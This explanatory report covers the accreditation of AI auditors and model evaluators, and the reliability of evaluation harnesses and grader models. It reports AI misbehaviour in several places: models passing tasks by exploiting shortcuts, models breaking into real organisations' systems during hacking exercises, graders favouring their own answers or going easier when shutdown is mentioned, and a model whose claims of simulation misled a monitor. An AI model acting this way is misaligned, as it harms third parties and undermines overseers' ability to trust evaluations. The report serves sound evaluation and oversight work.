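The rules are clearest for auditors of AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for these systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify them, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise.

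India's accreditation board reproduces many of the clauses in a checklist for certifiers, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor must have:

- a university education or training at an equivalent level
- four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing
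- ten days of auditing, or three complete audits, in the last five years, with supervision from a more experienced auditor

The earlier audits can cover other management systems, such as those for quality or information security. A team leader needs experience supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done that when the standard came out, so information security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

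The audit team as a whole, rather than each auditor, must understand algorithms, data quality, bias and the client's industry. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If the X-ray program missed more tumours in women than in men, for example, the auditors should be able to find out who was supposed to check the training data and why the check didn't work.

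One year of AI experience is probably enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it isn't enough to judge whether the company tested the X-ray program properly. The standard limits the harm by requiring each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, though a hospital that sees only a logo on the company's website may not know this.

The impartiality rules bar a certifier from advising its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not outsource the certification audit or carry out its clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It can teach public courses if it gives only general information. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the standard leaves in place the incentive that did so much harm in the Gujarat pollution audits.

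A certifier competing on price could also do less work, so ISO/IEC 42006 has a compulsory procedure for calculating audit time. In ISO's final draft, the calculation starts from the number of people who work on the AI during its life cycle and then adjusts for other factors. The certifier can divide the time among its auditors but can't reduce the total.

Sensiba, an audit firm, explains that part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time post. A company with 12 people who work only on AI and 8 who spend half their time on it has a headcount of 16. Sensiba warns that companies often leave support staff and outside contractors out of this count. Headcount is also only a rough guide to risk, because a team of five can adapt a powerful model for a hospital. The adjustments can correct for this, but only if the certifier understands what the team is doing.

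Evaluators of frontier models could usefully copy the rule on confidential material, under which the certifier must ask before the audit whether the client intends to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access.

### Assessing a product against the law

The EU's AI Act assigns some product assessments to notified bodies, the kind of organisation that failed to catch the fraud in the breast implant case. Under the text adopted in 2024, a notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must always have enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, data and law, and it must be able to judge any subcontractor's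 work itself.

These assessors need more technical skill than management auditors. They examine the developer's technical documents as well as its quality management, and if the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they have to run their own.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, the developer checks its own compliance and no notified body is involved. Outside assessment is mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, including many medical devices, so the X-ray program would probably need a notified body.

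The assessors also have little to assess yet. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but a 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. Without the rest, two competent notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether the same X-ray program is accurate enough.

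In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) try to make such assessments more systematic. Their process has set interview questions for everyone involved in a system, a grid for scoring how well the system follows good practice, and a report template based on accounting. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They found early evidence that it works in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system, though two cases can't show how many problems it misses.

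### Testing a frontier model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to do this. Developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable. To qualify, evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, have adequate information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

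That leaves open how much knowledge or independence is enough. On 15 July 2026 the EU's AI Office presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office wants evaluators who know the particular risk, are skilled in evaluation, and are free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants liked the proposal overall but raised some concerns, asked for clarifications, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

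The Office chose the organisations partly for their experience evaluating models, so some of them may later receive scores themselves. Their suggestions are useful because they know the work, but their approval is weak evidence that the requirements are strict enough. The Office describes its views as provisional.

The Office should set separate minimums for competence and independence, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. Boeing's representative was competent but not independent, while QinetiQ was independent of BAE but careless. Averaging the two scores might have made either look acceptable.

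Strict requirements could also backfire, because the fewer evaluators qualify, the easier it is for a developer to show that it searched and found none. The Office could largely prevent this by publishing a list of evaluators who meet its criteria. A developer that used none of them would then have to explain why.

Judging evaluators by their past work would be better than relying on their qualifications. A reviewer who reads a complete evaluation can see whether the tester tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, which a CV can't show. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that an EU network had reviewed outside evaluations at a workshop to help the Commission write rules for conducting them.

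Security has become a larger part of an evaluator's job since models broke out of their test environments in 2026. Some months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had recommended that evaluators use monitored devices or work on the developer's premises. They also proposed secure test environments that prevent leaks and stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. To limit how many people see all the sensitive material, they suggested splitting it among auditors.

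These measures mostly protect secrets, but someone who tests a model's hacking skills should also have to show that the model can't reach anyone else's computers. A small nonprofit may find both kinds of protection harder to afford than a large accounting firm that knows much less about AI.

### Certificates for AI auditors

Individuals can already get certified, mostly to audit organisations. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* requires an exam, five years' work experience with at least two in AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing such systems. That is about 37 eight-hour days, nearly four times the minimum in ISO/IEC 42006. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, offers its Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already hold its general auditing certificate or certain others.

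| Credential | Experience | Examination | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECB lead auditor | Five years' work, two of them in AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing | Exam | None beyond the required auditing experience |
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | An existing audit credential | Multiple choice | None |
| Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | Four years in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, and supervised audits | No standard exam | A competent evaluator watches an audit |
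| TÜV Rheinland functional safety engineer | Three years in functional safety | Exam after a course | None |

PECB's certificate has some of the strengths of the better functional safety certificates. Accreditation bodies recognise PECB under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people. PECB had a panel derive the areas of competence from a survey and the skills each job needs. The required hours also mean that holders have practical experience.

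The exams for these certificates also test recall more than judgement, which is the main weakness of the functional safety certificates. Watching an auditor at work is better, but the observer may overlook the same faults as the auditor. None of these credentials qualifies anyone to test a frontier model, since an auditor with 300 hours of experience may never have tried to get dangerous instructions out of one.

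A practical exam for model testers is feasible. An examiner could train a model to have a hidden ability or goal, mix it with ordinary models, and ask candidates to identify it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar exercise, in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find that objective. Three succeeded. The fourth could query the model but could not examine its internals or training data, so an exam would have to give candidates the access they will have on the job. The exam would also need many different models to give a reliable miss rate.

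### Who should approve the evaluators?

Clients currently have to judge evaluators for themselves. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, feels sorry for clients because they can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work. People's online profiles "sound amazing, but have they ever really done any of this?" Brown would create an accreditation system before anything else. Brown's firm would presumably benefit from a system that accredited it, but the problem is real, because the companies that most need outside help are the least able to judge who can provide it.

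Britain has started with the people who assess AI. The government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed a consortium of professional and standards bodies to draw up a code of ethics and a skills framework, as a basis for possible certification later. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* also puts skills and professional standards first. It then proposes that oversight bodies keep public registers, reassess members' competence, investigate complaints and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Setting standards first is slow, but a register is of little use until the people running it have agreed what members must be able to do.

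Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditing organisations, with different tiers and endorsements for specialities, so an organisation that tests models for biological risks would not automatically qualify to test their hacking skills. They want an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, a nonprofit modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

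*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal that would change auditors' incentives most. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and pay them with fees collected from the industry. A third party also chose and paid the auditor in the Gujarat trial. However, the fee system would be voluntary, so a developer that expected an unfavourable audit could stay out. The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so politicians might still influence who gets accredited or assigned.

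So far, American laws deal more with whether to evaluate models than with who is qualified to do it. The Federation lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among the laws that are making evaluation central to AI policy. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't set qualifications for those evaluators. The VET AI Act, a federal bill introduced in 2024, would have required the standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, and a committee to recommend criteria for certifying them.

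Other proposals differ on who would give final approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes some that would let private "independent verification organizations" certify models, and others that would have a government body approve AI systems before release. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better auditors wouldn't have fixed the narrow scope, because auditors can only report on what the law tells them to examine.

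### Is it too early for accreditation?

The main argument for waiting is that nobody knows enough about AI evaluation to write down what a good evaluator does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that all its projects involve helping the client define what "good" means. Brown finds that AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions, are the hardest to test because they can meet so many situations.

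An accreditation body that approved particular methods now could keep evaluators using those methods after they stopped working. Someone accredited in 2023 to test models with multiple-choice biology questions, for example, would be poorly prepared to test an agent that can plan an experiment and order the materials, but would still be certified. Evaluators with a better method would have to persuade the accreditation body to approve it before using it for official work.

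Accreditation could also reduce an already small supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so excluding all of them might leave too few. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People who recently worked for a developer could still help with narrow technical questions as subcontractors.

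Even ordinary rules on financial independence are hard to apply to AI evaluators. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal-sized clients to stay below 15 percent, and there are not many more than seven frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

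Whether a smaller pool is worth having depends on how well the accreditation test separates good evaluators from bad ones. Suppose 100 people offer to test models and 40 of them are good at it:

| Accreditation test | Good evaluators accredited | Weak evaluators accredited | Chance that a client picks a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 available | 60 available | 40% |
| Passes 80 percent of the good and 20 percent of the weak | 32 | 12 | 73% |
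| Passes half of each | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The useful test excludes eight good evaluators but makes a client much more likely to find one. The useless test halves the supply of evaluators without helping clients choose. It may even leave clients worse off, because the certificate gives them a reason to stop asking questions. A useless test is a real possibility, since certified fingerprint examiners missed about as many matches as uncertified ones.

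This is a good argument against accrediting model testers on their degrees, years of experience or knowledge of approved methods, but a much weaker one against accrediting them on what they can find. A hidden-problem exam doesn't require anyone to agree on the best method, since candidates can use whichever they like. Brown and Chowdhury are right that many important questions have no agreed answer, such as an AI system's long-term effects on its users, and an exam couldn't cover those. But it could cover abilities that the examiner put into a model, because the examiner knows they are there.

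An accreditation body could enforce rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and security now, without waiting for the science of evaluation to mature, because other professions have used similar rules for decades. It could introduce the practical exam one speciality at a time, beginning with risks for which examiners can build realistic test models. The first accreditations could last only a year or two, because models and methods change quickly. Newcomers could work under an accredited lead evaluator until they had enough experience to take the exam, much as trainee auditors do under ISO/IEC 42006.

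## Can an AI model be trusted to grade another?

Many AI evaluations depend on two tools that nobody has to qualify. One is the evaluation harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, runs its actions and records the scores. The other is a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's work, usually because the task has no single correct answer. A developer may cite these scores in a safety case without anyone repeating what the tools did, so a fault in either tool can go unnoticed, as it can in a coverage tool.

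### Faults in benchmarks and test environments

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well AI models repair software. Each of its 500 problems gives the model a bug report from a real Python project, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

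In 49 of these, the tests rejected correct repairs over details that didn't matter. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct repair with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

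OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16 percent of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw.

Tests that reject correct work make a model seem less capable than it is, which is dangerous when a safety case claims that the model can't yet do something. Some models had also seen the solutions in training, which raises their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning recalled a detail from the project's release notes. These two errors shift scores in opposite directions, so a score affected by both can still look plausible.

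Scoring can also overstate what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tasks by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

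Other harness faults cause harm outside the test. In 2026 the evaluation company Irregular provided hacking exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a made-up company's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company had noticed. Models got into the systems of three real organisations, one of which shared its name with a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also attacked a real website because of a setup error in Irregular's tests. Anthropic later criticised its models' conduct as well, but believes the break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended.

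A known-answer test could have revealed the open connection. Before each exercise, a script could try to load an outside web page from every machine the model can use, and start the exercise only if all the attempts fail. Aviation's DO-330 requires a similar step for qualified tools.

### How a grader model works

Suppose a chatbot advises someone with chest pain to rest. To check whether the advice is safe, the harness sends the grader a prompt with the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". The grader gives a verdict on each criterion, often with reasons, and the harness extracts the verdicts and calculates a score. A grader can also give a single overall mark, or compare two answers and pick the better one.

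Even when a grader is right, the program that extracts its verdict can get it wrong. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had graders write either "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" on a separate line. Its program looks for "UNSAFE" first, because that word contains "SAFE". A program that looked for "SAFE" first could record every "UNSAFE" verdict as "SAFE".

The main reason to use AI graders is that there is often too much material for people to read. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like those in Irregular's exercises, it started with about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work.

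AI graders also apply the same rubric to every answer and don't get tired, which makes it easier to compare models tested months apart. Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard. In the VeeReview study of code checking, the human raters agreed with each other too little for their verdicts to serve as a reference.

### How often graders are wrong

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as graders on tasks where a program could work out the right verdict. The graders were right 81 to 91 percent of the time when judging whether an answer had followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. Their accuracy ranged from 46 to 97 percent when they judged whether code would pass a given test.

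Measuring how often graders agree with human experts is harder, because experts' time is expensive. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, includes a set of cases for comparing graders with doctors. Five large models scored above 0.6 on these cases, where 1 is perfect. Pombal and colleagues say this is in the range HealthBench's makers consider solid. That may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but it leaves many individual verdicts in doubt.

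AI graders sometimes disagree with experts about what matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly flagged a clause imposing a three-year commercial commitment. The grader failed the agent for missing a punctuation error, but a human expert sided with the agent. The paper also finds that graders reward code for clear names and tidy structure, and give too little weight to faults that only show up when the program runs. A safety reviewer would mostly be looking for those faults.

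The order of the answers can also change which one a grader prefers, according to earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Testers can address this by running each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Pombal and colleagues did this and recorded a tie if the grader picked different winners.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how an answer's length affects the rank AI models give it. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may be more complete, but the paper also cites an experiment in which long answers got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

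The same study measured whether graders prefer their own work. If the other seven models place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Four of them show why the choice of measure matters:

| Grader | Places by which it raised its own answers | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
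|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The other graders, like Claude Opus 5 itself, usually put the Opus answers first, and they placed the Qwen models' answers even lower than the Qwen models did. The last column alone would therefore be misleading, because it would make Opus look like the most biased grader and the Qwen models look modest.

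Hiding who wrote each answer hardly reduces the graders' bias. The main experiment hid the names, and when the researchers revealed them for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The graders were probably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they used.

The other seven models could be wrong, and the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by using a program to determine the right verdicts. Some of their graders were over 50 percent more likely to pass a failing answer if they had written it themselves. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, although it was the most accurate grader overall.

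This bias can arise without favouritism. A model that could identify the flaw in its code would probably have written the code differently, so it may repeat the original mistake when grading, as programmers do when they test their own work. A majority vote among five graders from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, as expected given how much different models' mistakes overlap.

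Pombal and colleagues also found more bias on criteria that describe something bad than on criteria that describe something good. This matters for safety work because a grader that looks for dangerous conduct applies criteria that describe something bad.

### What the guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

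In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft with more specific advice for outside evaluators. The network is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators validate automated scores "against human judgements on a representative sample". It recommends the same check for AI models that scan transcripts for cheating or other specific behaviour. The network also advises evaluators to check graders for bias, log their verdicts and consider using several graders.

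One technique the network suggests is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-graded sample to correct a large automated one. Suppose a grader passes 80 percent of 10,000 answers. People also grade 200 of these, and on that sample the grader passes 82 percent while the people pass 76 percent. The grader's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected rate is about 74 percent. The correction improves the estimate of the overall pass rate, but it doesn't show which of the other answers the grader got wrong.

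Readers also need to know which model did the grading. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose the grader's prompt and model version, and how extensively people audited its scores.

The network's advice gives no sample size or minimum level of agreement. It also does not cover tests of AI agents or of how models tend to behave, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

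A representative sample works well for validating scores on ordinary tasks but poorly for validating a search for rare events. If one transcript in 10,000 shows dangerous conduct, a representative sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. In that case, a grader that passed every transcript would agree with the human reviewers every time.

### Classifying a grader that screens transcripts

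No standard yet requires anyone to qualify a grader model, so this example applies the car industry's rules for tools by analogy. Suppose a developer uses an AI agent for its own programming work and collects a million transcripts. A grader model checks them for dangerous conduct, such as switching off a monitoring system, and people read only the transcripts it flags. The developer's safety case claims that the agent has never behaved dangerously.

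The tool impact is TI2, because the grader could miss exactly what the safety case says never happened. Error detection is TD3, because a miss would come to light only by luck. That makes the tool confidence level TCL3, the one that calls for the most evidence. (In aviation the same grader might need only TQL-5, the least strict level, because it can't insert a fault and replaces only the reading that people would otherwise do.)

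The harness needs a rating as well, since it delivers the transcripts and records the verdicts:

| Possible failure | At first | Added check | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness never sends a transcript to the grader | TCL3 | Match the list of stored transcripts against the list of graded ones | TCL1 |
| The harness records "unsafe" as "safe" | TCL3 | Send known dangerous cases through the whole system every day | TCL1 |
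| The grader passes dangerous conduct | TCL3 | Have a second grader from another family read every transcript | TCL2 at best |

The first failure has already happened in Anthropic's original search for incidents, which overlooked a set of transcripts that also came from tests with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident. The second grader rates no better than TCL2 because it will probably share some of the first one's mistakes.

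The grader therefore still needs qualification. The developer can't show that a language model was built to a safety standard, and a new version has no track record, so the developer has to validate the grader with a known-answer test. The grader must catch all of 299 dangerous transcripts for the developer to be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below 1 percent. If the test covers five kinds of dangerous conduct equally, it has about 60 examples of each, only enough to show a miss rate below about 5 percent for any one kind. The test also needs perhaps 1,000 harmless transcripts, because a grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million harmless transcripts would leave people with 10,000 to read.

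Real examples are scarce. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but that shows only that the miss rate is below about 53 percent. Most of the 299 would have to come from staged exercises or altered real transcripts. Someone other than the grader's developers should prepare them, and nobody should use them to adjust the grader's prompt. These examples may still be easier to spot than real cases, as the planted bugs were in NIST's exercises for code analysis tools.

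People should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passes. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the rate of dangerous conduct among the passed transcripts is probably below one in 1,000. In a million transcripts that could still mean nearly 1,000 cases, so this check can't show that the agent has never done anything dangerous. But it can reveal a common kind of misconduct that nobody thought to put in the known-answer test. People are more likely to find rare cases if they also read the transcripts the two graders disagreed on.

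The developer should repeat the whole known-answer test whenever the grader's version, prompt or rubric changes. It should also do so when the agent is updated, because the new agent may misbehave in ways that the old test didn't include. Suppliers can also change how they run a model without giving it a new name. The network warns that such changes can be hard to detect from overall results, which is another reason to send known cases through the system every day. After retesting a new grader, the developer should have it reread the old transcripts. Any dangerous conduct it finds that the old grader didn't flag is a real miss and worth adding to the test.

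### A tool that might react to being tested

One objection to AI graders has no precedent in the standards for tools. Unlike a coverage tool, a grader model might recognise a known-answer test and grade it more carefully than usual. It might also be more lenient towards a model that resembles it, or change its verdict because of the consequences for the model it is grading.

Gupta and colleagues tested the last possibility. They gave three graders the same 1,520 answers four times, changing only one sentence in the instructions. In one version there was no mention of consequences. In the others, low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The table gives the share of subtly harmful answers on one benchmark that each grader marked as unsafe:

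| Grader | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three became more lenient whenever the instructions mentioned consequences. A wish to protect the other model doesn't explain the pattern well, because the threat of shutdown affected DeepSeek-R1 less than the promise of release did. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with some randomness, so part of its shift may be chance. The three models are old and much weaker than current ones. Still, a fall from 33.1 to 23.3 percent means the grader missed about 15 more of 150 harmful answers because of one sentence unrelated to them.

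Reading the grader's reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in all 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences.

The evidence on whether models recognise tests comes from models under evaluation, not from graders. OpenAI cites a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to underperform. It answered correctly anyway, but in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control version. Developers use the same kinds of models to grade others, so graders may also notice when they are being tested.

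The model being graded can also influence the verdict. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents in Irregular's exercises. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case in which a model published malicious software. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A second grader that sees only the model's actions would be less likely to make this mistake, though it would miss plans that the model had written down but not yet carried out.

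Developers can test for some of these problems more easily than they could with a human assessor. They can give a grader the same transcript a thousand times with different wording, and it won't remember the earlier attempts unless they let it. They can add and remove a sentence about consequences, as Gupta and colleagues did, or replace one model's name with another's. They can also mix known dangerous cases into the daily workload, as the Houston forensic laboratory does with its analysts, and leave out what the verdicts are for. A grader that recognises the planted cases could still pass, so developers should first check whether another model can tell them apart from real transcripts.
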